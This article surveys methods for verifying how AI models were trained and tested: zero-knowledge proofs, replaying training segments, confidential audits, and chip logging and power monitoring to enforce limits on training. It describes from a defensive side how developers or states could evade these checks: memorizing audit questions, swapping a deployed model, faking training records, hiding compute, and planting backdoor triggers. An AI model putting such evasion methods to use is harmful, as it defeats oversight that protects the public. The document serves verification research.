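In 2023, Garg and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training and built one for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) says their work shows that such proofs can be practical for simple models, but that it doesn't address the scale and structure of deep networks.

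Training a deep network may take a very large number of steps. If the prover made a separate proof for each one, the verifier would have to check them all. Recursive proofs avoid this. After step 2, the prover makes a single proof that it carried out step 2 correctly and that it has a proof of step 1 that the verifier's program accepts. The proof after step 3 covers step 3 and the proof from step 2, and so on. The verifier checks only the last proof, which is no longer than the first.

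This works because the verifier's program is small enough that the prover can prove what the program would output. The proofs must also be proofs of knowledge, as SNARKs are, so that the prover shows it actually has an acceptable proof of the earlier steps.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a system called Kaizen. In tests on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each training step took 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train, because there is a valid proof after every step.

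### Fine-tuning a language model

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, prove the fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has eight columns, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The proof must still cover the forward and backward passes through the large, unchanged matrices. *zkLoRA* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, describes the update as plain gradient descent.

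| System | Model | Examples per step | Time to prove one step | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 16 | 15 minutes | 0.13 s for all steps so far |
| VeriLoRA | LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 122 s | 1.87 s for each step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT, 13 billion | 1 | 249 s | 3.73 s for each step |

The VeriLoRA figures exclude the time needed to commit to the weights, which adds 156 to 554 seconds. Liao and colleagues describe their system as about three orders of magnitude slower than training without a proof, but their timings suggest a smaller gap. A step with the 3-billion-parameter model takes 0.89 seconds without a proof, and proving it takes 137 times as long, or 312 times with the commitments.

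At this speed, proving a modest fine-tuning job is feasible. Proofs for fine-tuning the smaller model on 16,000 examples would take about 23 days on one GPU. The developer already knows the weights after every step, so it could divide the work among 23 GPUs and finish in about a day.

However, verifying a training step takes about twice as long as running it (1.87 seconds against 0.89). A verifier who had the weights, the data and a similar GPU could rerun the training in less time than it takes to check the proofs. VeriLoRA is therefore useful mainly when the weights or data have to stay secret. Recursion would reduce the verifier's work but add to the prover's.

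### The distance from a frontier model

Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step. At that rate, proving a training run of a million steps would take more than 28 years. The largest language models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and each of their training steps processes far more data.

This calculation is a poor guide to what a well-funded developer could do with many machines and newer methods. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* also covers zkDL, a system that processes layers and training steps in parallel. zkDL proves the forward and backward passes for a 10-million-parameter network in tens of seconds, though this figure comes from its own paper and not from a comparison with Kaizen on the same machine.

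The cost relative to ordinary training is a better guide. If VeriLoRA's factor of 137 applied to a full training run that cost $100 million, the proof would cost almost $14 billion. This is also only an illustration, and the real cost may be higher, because full training changes every weight at every step and the prover would have to commit to the whole model each time. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

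### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can avoid most of this work by checking only some of the steps. Liao and colleagues describe VeriML, an early system for simple models. In VeriML, the trainer commits to the intermediate states of the run and later proves a random sample of the steps.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method that does not use cryptographic proofs. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, and records which examples it uses between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because floating-point results vary between machines, the verifier has to accept small differences. Later work found that proof-of-learning was less secure than Jia and colleagues had claimed.

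Random samples easily miss rare cheating, and a developer may need to cheat in only one interval of training, for example by replacing the weights with those of a different model and then continuing honestly. A verifier who repeats 100 of 10,000 intervals at random would have a 1% chance of choosing that one. Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the intervals in which the weights changed most, which makes a sudden replacement much riskier for the developer. A developer could still try to spread the change over many intervals.

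*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies sealed records and selective re-running to a more limited case, in which a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model.

### Repeating the whole run

In optimistic verifiable training, an independent auditor repeats the entire run, and everyone else accepts the developer's claim unless the auditor contests it. The method used to be unreliable because an honest auditor with a different GPU got slightly different weights, and these differences grew over many steps.

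Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to make the auditor's training run match the developer's exactly. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round the intermediate results. If they round to two decimals and one GPU gives 0.73121 while the other gives 0.73122, both get 0.73. Rounding fails only near a boundary, where 0.73499 becomes 0.73 and 0.73501 becomes 0.74. For values close to a boundary, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. An adaptive threshold determines what counts as close, so the record doesn't have to include every number.

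With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results on three different types of NVIDIA GPU. They tested it on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 with 117 million, for both full training and fine-tuning. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and developers train them on many chips at once, so this is only a first step.

Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. If the final weights differ, the two parties can compare fingerprints of the weights from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, they need about 20 comparisons to find the first step on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only that step. As in debate, this protects the judge only if at least one party is honest.

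Repeating the run roughly doubles the computation needed for training, which is far less than a factor of 137. But the auditor has to see the data and the weights, and needs enough hardware to carry out the run. For a frontier model, the only possible auditors might be the developer's competitors and a few governments. Liang and colleagues cite the need for such an auditor as a reason to look for other methods.

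### Scores from a reward model

Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove training on fixed examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model generates its own answers and a separate reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A complete proof would have to show that the model generated the answers, that the declared reward model gave them those scores, and that the updates were computed from those scores.

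*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for the second part. When a company offers its reward model as a service, a customer may worry that the company uses a cheaper model or returns a score that belongs to a different request. Proving the calculation alone isn't enough, because an ordinary proof of a score remained valid after all six kinds of substitution tested, such as changing the request it belonged to. The proofs in *VRMaaS* tie each score to a particular request, a committed set of weights, the numerical settings and the version of the verifier's software. With these proofs, the verifier rejected every substitution in the tests.

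For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a proof of one score takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to verify. If a training run used a million scores, proving them all would take at least 19 months on one GPU. Liao, Xi and colleagues suggest using the method for delayed audits and for settling payments, where speed matters less.

The system also has two technical limits. It proves the score of an integer version of the reward model, which agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99% of comparisons between two answers. The proof also doesn't cover converting the text into the lists of numbers that represent it. If the company does the conversion, an auditor needs another way to confirm that the numbers belong to the right answer.

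The researchers say their proofs don't show that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If it gives high scores to flattery, the proofs will still confirm those scores, and the trained model will learn to flatter.

### What a perfect proof would settle

If proofs of training added no overhead and never failed, a regulator could be certain that a developer had used particular data and followed particular rules. The proof would also rule out undeclared steps in the run, such as a final round of fine-tuning on secret examples to plant a hidden behaviour. Combined with a proof that an output came from the committed weights, it would link the reply a customer receives to the dataset used to train the model.

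A developer could also prove that certain documents are not in the committed dataset, such as the questions from a test it later reports scores on. This would rule out exact copies, but reworded versions of the questions might still be there.

Some properties of a model depend on how it was trained, and testing the finished model can't establish them. One example is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the weights, usually by adding random noise during training. Verifying that the developer added enough noise requires checking the training procedure. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 system that proves a model was trained with differential privacy, but note that it can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

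The proof wouldn't show that the data are harmless. If someone has planted documents that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, a developer who trains on them correctly still gets a valid proof. The commitment would still help investigators later, because the developer couldn't swap the dataset for a clean one. But when the proof is zero-knowledge, outsiders don't see the data, so either someone they trust has to inspect the dataset or the developer has to prove further facts about it.

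A proof about one training run does not show whether there were others. A developer could train a second, more dangerous model in secret, or train 50 models and publish a proof only for the one that looks best. Detecting undeclared runs requires other evidence, such as data from monitoring chips.

Finally, nobody can currently predict in detail how a large model will behave from its data and training program. Two developers could follow the same declared procedure with different seeds, produce valid proofs, and still get models that react differently to an unusual request. To learn what a model does, people have to test the finished weights. Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on chosen tests rather than how it was trained, mainly because this takes far less computation.

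## Auditing a model whose weights stay secret

An outside tester usually needs a copy of a model's weights or access through the developer's servers. Developers rarely share their weights, and a tester who works through the servers can't tell which model is answering. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets the developer run the test and prove the score without revealing the weights.

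### Committing before the test

The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule L and the range of scores that counts as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights θ.
3. The auditor reveals the test sequences S.
4. The developer runs the model on S and proves that v = L(f_θ(S)), where v is the score and f_θ is the model with the committed weights.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether v is in the range.

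Swapping steps 2 and 3 would ruin the audit. A developer who saw 3,000 test questions first could train the model to memorize the answers and score perfectly, however badly it handled other questions. The proof would still be valid, because it certifies only the score of these weights on these questions. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) had already treated tests that only the tester knows separately from tests that the model's creator knows in advance.

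The developer also must not be able to guess the questions, and the auditor can use them only once. If a developer fails the audit, changes the model and tries again, the auditor needs new questions and should publish the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of passing will pass about once in 20 attempts, so a developer that can hide its failures can pass by repeating the audit.

The default scoring rule is the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Other rules build on it. The difference in loss between two sets of texts can measure fairness, and a very low loss on one document suggests that the model memorized it. For safety, the auditor can measure the loss on a set of refusals. Liang and colleagues cite results in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on it from 1.32 to 0.99. Their proof is precise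 enough to show a difference of this size, but the auditor needs separate experiments to decide what counts as a pass on each new task.

### What the prototype measured

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds, and for a model with 13 billion it takes 131 seconds. Verification takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes 138 to 206 seconds more, but the developer has to do this only once per model. Proving time grows more slowly than model size. A proof takes 8.3 times as long for a model with 104 times as many parameters.

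These figures are for a single sequence of 512 tokens and cover only the main operations. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately, using synthetic numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the results. They estimated some times from measurements at other sizes. They didn't time a complete audit or report a score for any real model, and nobody has yet tested the system as a whole, so the totals are best read as estimates.

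The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers. As with Sable, this copy may not behave exactly like the original. Unless the developer serves this copy, the model customers use might fail in ways that the one that passed the audit does not.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the chance that the auditor accepts a false score is about 2⁻¹²⁷, so almost all the uncertainty in the audit comes from the choice of test.

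### Earlier audits

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for developers to prove which answers a model gave to a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Each proof includes a fingerprint of the weights, so anyone can check that all the answers came from the same model. The method works for many kinds of model but is slow. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds, and a reply needs a proof for every token.

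Because the benchmark is public, a developer could train a model to do well on it, serve that same model and pass every check, as South and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a company or regulator could prevent this by keeping a benchmark off the internet.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that also lets the auditor ask about the training data. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The auditor can then choose any function of the data and weights, and the developer computes it and proves that the result is correct. An audit for copyright violations, for example, compares every training image with a copyright holder's work. That audit cost $108 for a dataset of about 1,000 flower pictures.

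zkLLMPoT can't answer such questions, because its proof doesn't involve the training data. On the other hand, ZKAudit depends on a proof of training, which is far too expensive for large language models. Both systems reveal the model's architecture.

Proofs of fairness can avoid test questions, which leaves the developer nothing to memorize. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of simple, fully connected networks without revealing their weights. *FairZK* (2025) describes a faster method that calculates a measure of fairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs. But the summary has to describe the people the model will actually judge, and the proof covers only the chosen measure.

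| System | What the developer proves | When the developer learns the test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Answers to a public benchmark | Before committing | 2,781 s per token for 250,000 parameters |
| ZKAudit | The value of a function of the data and weights | After committing | $108 for the copyright check |
| FairZK | A measure of fairness | There is no test set | 343 s for 47 million parameters |
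| zkLLMPoT | A score on the auditor's sequences | After committing | 131 s per sequence for 13 billion parameters, main operations only |

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that customers send to a model, and the model handles all of them properly. If it fails on a share p of all prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in the sample is

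(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random prompts is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. An auditor who sees no failures in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about 0.1% of prompts. In general, n random prompts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

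At 10 million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% amounts to 10,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the audit can't rule out 10,000. The table shows how the bound improves as the audit uses more prompts. The last column assumes that each prompt and its reply fit together into one 512-token sequence, which takes 131 seconds to prove.

| Random prompts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day the audit can't rule out | Proving time on one GPU |
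|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 11 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 4.5 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 15 months |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 125 years |

A developer could divide the work among many GPUs, but would still need three days' worth of traffic to bound failures at one a day. Someone also has to decide whether each reply is a failure.

The 3/n bound applies only if there are no failures. With three failures in 3,000 prompts, the upper bound rises to about 0.26%. Estimating a share that isn't close to zero takes many more samples. In one audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether someone was suppressing an item in a film recommender by estimating how highly it ranked compared with the others. They needed 600 samples to get within five percentage points and 14,979 to get within one. By the same formula, getting within a tenth of a point would take about 1.5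 million.

### Rare failures and changes in use

The bound applies only to the mix of prompts the auditor sampled. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns drug doses for infants, and the model gets half of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is 0.005%, so it has an 86% chance of answering 3,000 random prompts without a failure. A hospital chain then starts using the model, and such questions rise to 2% of all prompts. The failure rate is now 1%, or 100,000 failures a day, even though the weights haven't changed and the proof of the original score is still valid.

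An auditor who anticipates such changes can test each category of prompts separately. If about 5,300 prompts in each of ten categories produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that all ten failure rates are below 0.1%. The overall rate then stays below 0.1% no matter how the mix of categories changes, as long as the prompts within each category stay similar. This bound doesn't cover uses that nobody anticipated.

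Random sampling offers little protection against people who look for failures. If one prompt in a million gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker needs to find only one and can then share it. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase that someone planted in training, a random test has practically no chance of catching it.

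Auditors can search for prompts that might make the model fail and include them in the test, since the proof works for any inputs they choose. But a pass covers only the prompts tested and doesn't bound the overall failure rate. To rule out a failure completely, the developer would have to prove that it cannot occur on any possible input.

The auditor also needs a representative sample of real prompts, and usually only the developer has them. The developer could leave out the difficult ones before handing over its records. To guard against this, it could commit to each record as it comes in and let the auditor choose entries at random, but the auditor would then see what customers wrote.

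### What the score measures

In zkLLMPoT, the developer doesn't know the test sequences when it commits to the weights, but it knows the scoring rule. It can therefore train the model to score well under that rule, which may not measure what the auditor cares about.

The loss on a set of refusals measures how much probability a model gives to the exact words in the set, so a model that refuses just as firmly in other words may score worse. A model could also score well by learning to start with a standard refusal, even if it then answered the harmful question. The loss would reflect this only if the test sequences continued past the refusal.

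Averages can hide serious failures. If the loss is 0.1 on 2,999 refusals and 10 on the remaining one, the average is only 0.103. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better for white and male faces. If the developer publishes a proof of every answer, rather than of the average alone, outsiders can later find such differences, but competitors can also copy the model more easily from its answers.

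The auditor could have the developer prove that the replies came from the committed model, then have people judge them instead of scoring them by formula. People can make judgments that nobody can write as a formula, but someone has to read 3,000 replies, and readers make mistakes too. Liang and colleagues say that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for a particular use.

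### Whether a better model was possible

A buyer may also want to know whether a model is about as good as it could be. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked when a seller can prove this to a buyer who has much less data than training requires. The statement is

error(h) ≤ best error in H + ε,

where h is the seller's model, H is a family of possible models and ε is a small margin. Both error rates refer to the buyer's own kind of data. The buyer can estimate the first from a random sample. The second is harder, because an error rate of 15% may be excellent for a difficult task and poor for an easy one.

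Consider a lender that approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. A seller offers a cutoff that is wrong for 16% of applicants. To show that no other cutoff is much better, the seller points out two groups:

- 15% of applicants earn less than €30,000 and would repay the loan.
- 15% earn more than €30,000 and would not repay it.

Any cutoff at or below €30,000 approves the whole second group, and any higher cutoff rejects the whole first group. So every cutoff is wrong for at least 15% of applicants, and the seller's error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest possible. The buyer only has to check the three percentages on a random sample.

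For rules that combine d separate cutoffs, the seller sends d such pairs of groups. Training requires data roughly in proportion to d, but the amount the buyer needs to check the proof grows only as √d. If d is 10,000, the buyer needs about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In this protocol, the seller's error rate may be up to twice the best possible, plus ε.

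The savings are limited. According to Shafer's *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026), a buyer needs at least on the order of √d examples for every family, where d is a standard measure of the family's complexity. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a family for which checking takes almost as much data as training. The families they studied are mathematically simple and very different from language models. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs.

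Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a developer may carry out every step of training correctly and still get a poor model, for instance because training got stuck. A proof of training would accept that model, while their verifier should reject it. But even the best model in a family may not be safe enough to use.

Each buyer may also have different data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate that a developer publishes once and every user can check against their own data. Many training methods use the answers to a long series of statistical questions about the data, where each question depends on earlier answers. The certificate lists the answers, and the user tests them all on one sample. For k questions, the data needed for training grows roughly as √k, while the data needed to check the certificate grows only as log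 k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14.

If the user's check succeeds, the model is valid for that user's data, even if the developer trained it on different data. This addresses the problem of changes in use, but the user has to repeat the steps of the training algorithm, so the method saves data but not computing time. The developer also has to publish the model, so the method can't be used when the weights must stay secret.

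### From the audited model to the deployed one

South and colleagues warn of a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. In it, a company makes a safe version of its model that performs somewhat worse, publishes that version's test results, and then serves the original to customers.

Customers can detect when a provider uses a different model if it has to prove that its replies came from the weights the auditor tested. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge only some replies, either at random or when something looks wrong. The provider replies immediately and has to produce a proof later only if challenged. Since it can't predict which replies customers will challenge, it risks exposure every time it uses another model.

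*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) combines the two parts for models that sort people into categories. It offers a proof that the committed model is fair and a guarantee that the provider uses this model for the vast majority of requests. A lender could still use a different model on a few selected applicants.

Another option is to run the test inside a protected area of a chip, which signs a record of the model and the test. The auditor then has to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) favours this approach and calls zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve's results from November 2026 have made that judgment outdated, although its proofs still take many times as much computation as running the model. *Show Me You Comply... Without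 Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks that outsiders can repeat without trusting any hardware, and checking a sample when requests arrive constantly.

A deployed product contains more than the weights. The provider may add hidden instructions to each prompt, block some replies with a filter or let the model use other programs. An audit of the model alone would miss failures caused by the hidden instructions and count failures that the filter normally blocks. The developer can also commit to the instructions and the filter, but then the auditor has to test the whole combination and retest it whenever the developer changes any part.

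## Verifying limits on AI training between rival companies or states

An audit starts with a model that its developer has submitted for testing. Companies or states that agree to limit AI training have a harder task, because each also needs evidence that its rivals aren't secretly training a model that breaks the agreement. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might get this evidence from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

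The prover is the company or state that owns the chips, and the verifier is a government or an international inspectorate. The prover must show that none of the chips took part in a large training run that broke the agreed rules. These rules could limit the total computation, the training data or a model's scores on tests of dangerous skills. Shavit assumes that the owner will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, and treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

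### From a chip's memory to a training run

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a cluster holds part of the weights and updates it throughout training. Shavit uses these numbers as a fingerprint of the run:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work and hashes the weights in memory. The owner keeps the weights, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
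2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints of the full weights. The verifier receives only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They compare serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer names the run that produced those weights. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats short segments of the run and checks that the results match the logged weights.
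5. The same cluster then checks whether the run followed the rules.

In the first step, the verifier has to trust the firmware and its author, because a chipmaker that colludes with the owner could add a way to switch off the logging. The firmware must log the weights at random moments, since an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. It also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and therefore expected that some chips would have to be exempt from logging and so fall outside the guarantee.

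Inspections are necessary because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Most such attacks leave physical damage that would be very hard to hide, so a verifier who can recognize tampering doesn't have to trust the chip completely.

The fourth step is the least secure. A dishonest developer could claim that the logged weights were the random starting point of a run, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a public program generates from a short seed. But the developer knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a fake one than the training cost. Proof-of-learning, the checkpoint method from 2021, was not designed to withstand such an opponent, and Shavit left a provably secure replacement as an open problem.

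### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share q of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of them logged its weights during the run with probability w. Then s random inspections all miss the run with probability

(1 − qw)ˢ.

An owner with 100,000 H100s would need about 3,860 of them, or 3.9%, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, if each chip ran at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging them at least once during the run. With a little over 60 inspections a month, inspectors would then have a 90% chance of finding the run. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the owner, because inspectors get more chances to find each one.

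Weights logged before a run reaches the limit do not prove a violation, because the owner might still have stopped in time. So if the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the calculation applies to a run that reaches twice that. To catch smaller violations, a verifier has to set a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Catching runs as small as GPT-3's (about 3 × 10²³ operations) would take 2.4 million inspections a year, even with ten million ordinary H100s. The scheme therefore suits only the largest runs, and faster chips make it harder because a run of a given size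 needs fewer chips.

### Testing whether the developer used the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper tests for the training record. They found that a language model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

average loss on held-out examples − loss on d,

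where both losses come from W. In a genuine record, this difference is on average largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on d, and then slowly fades. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the data, the peak is missing. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

A second measure stops the developer from finding a harmless dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The developer has to hash the whole dataset, together with a short number of its choice, and use the result as the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document then produces a completely different order, which won't match the peaks in the checkpoints. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

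Choi and colleagues tried several ways of faking a training record with GPT-2. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped and the model failed a test of its memory of the earlier data. Inserting averages of the two sets of weights hid the jump, but these invented checkpoints failed the memory test. The test could also detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of a segment's data.

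Secretly added data are harder to find, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of documents the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the weights changed more than usual, and retraining the segment confirmed the difference. But they acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would escape their tests, as would the few documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour. The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a common part of training language models.

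### Replaying segments at random

To save computation, the verifier can retrain a random sample of segments, much like spot-checking a model's replies. Suppose the record has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. The chance that 300 random segments are all genuine is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The verifier therefore finds at least one false segment about 95% of the time while repeating only 3% of the run. If the record had 100,000 segments and 1% were false, 300 replays would still give about a 95% chance of finding one, and would repeat 0.3% of the run.

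If only one segment in a thousand is false, the chance of finding a false one falls to 26%, so the verifier should also replay any segments that look suspicious in the other tests.

These figures also assume that a replay always shows whether a segment is false, although the verifier has to tolerate small differences between machines. If a replay detects only 80% of false segments, the 95% chance drops to 91%. If it wrongly flags one honest segment in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 replays is 26%. A false accusation could do great harm in an agreement between rival states, so inspectors would need to examine any flagged segment more closely before drawing conclusions.

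### Three ways to keep the secrets

Companies and states will not want to hand their weights, data and code to a rival. A zero-knowledge proof of training would solve this problem, but Shavit considered such proofs far too slow for large runs. They are faster now, but still require too much computation for a frontier model.

Another option is trusted hardware. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software and holds a private key that its owner can't read. With remote attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a statement of which program it ran on which data. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine encrypted inputs and see only an agreed result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that the UK AI Security Institute has already used this feature in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

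The same features have to withstand a state that owns the chips and can take them apart. A state that extracts a key can sign false statements. Baker and colleagues consider the protections in current AI chips unlikely to be robust. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

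The third option is to repeat parts of the run in a jointly controlled data centre. In Shavit's version, the verifier supplies the hashes of the training record and the developer supplies the data behind them. The computers check the data against the hashes, replay the chosen segments and output only "passed" or "failed". Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier provide and operate the computers, while the developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.

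| Method | Cost | Readiness | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 137 times ordinary computation in one fine-tuning system | Prototypes for model outputs and fine-tuning, but not for frontier training | A failed cryptographic assumption or a bug in the proof software |
| Trusted hardware with attestation | Little extra computation, but perhaps millions of new chips | Already in some AI chips, but probably not secure against a state that owns them | A stolen key, a hidden flaw in the design or physical tampering |
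| Re-running in a joint data centre | A few per cent of the training run, plus the site and storage for the records | Methods tested on small models, but shared sites still to be built | A fake record that passes the tests, sabotaged computers or a leak |

The joint data centre looks like the most practical option for rivals who want to check a declared training run soon. It needs far less computation than a proof, and the verifier doesn't have to trust that the processors on the developer's premises produce accurate reports. But the two sides would need hardware that can reproduce the run, and they would have to rely on tests that nobody has proved secure.

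### Hidden work in a known data centre

Proofs and replays cover only the work a developer declares. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres. A violator will exploit whichever check is weakest, so excellent proofs about declared training add little if training is easy to hide.

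They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all these tasks. They judge that the three that rely on people could be ready soonest. The technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Since 2025, several researchers have worked on taps and sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The owner would later have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. The design is schematic so far, and it does not cover data centres without such a device.

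Power readings are easier to collect but don't limit hidden computation very tightly. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that a record of power use can't rule out, as a share of declared capacity. For A100 chips, this share was 1.16 in the worst case, more than the declared capacity itself. They also constructed a schedule that used the expected energy and still hid at least 0.41 of declared capacity. The maximum share fell to 0.059 when the verifier could repeat the declared work under the observed conditions and the other restrictions were tightest.

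In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, even 5.9% would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, or more than 10²⁶ operations a year.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a narrower question. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's electric current and fitted a statistical model to the periods of permitted use, when the GPU was idle or running a trained model. A monitor based on this statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways.

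The two results are compatible because the first covers every way of hiding work that is consistent with the power readings, while the second covers five disguises that the researcher thought of. The second method also detects training where all training is forbidden, which is easier than telling a permitted run from a forbidden one. If the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning what normal use looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

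### Undeclared chips

A proof about one chip can't show that no others exist, so inspectors could examine every registered chip and still miss a training run on unregistered ones. At full speed, about 4,000 H100s could carry out a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is only 0.2 to 0.3% of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, though a violator would need more than 4,000 because real training uses chips less efficiently.

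Shavit proposes starting the register at the chip factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would count chips there and follow them through packaging and sale to their final owners, and random visits would confirm that the owners still had them. The states involved would also have to detect any new factory, for example by tracking the specialized machines it needs.

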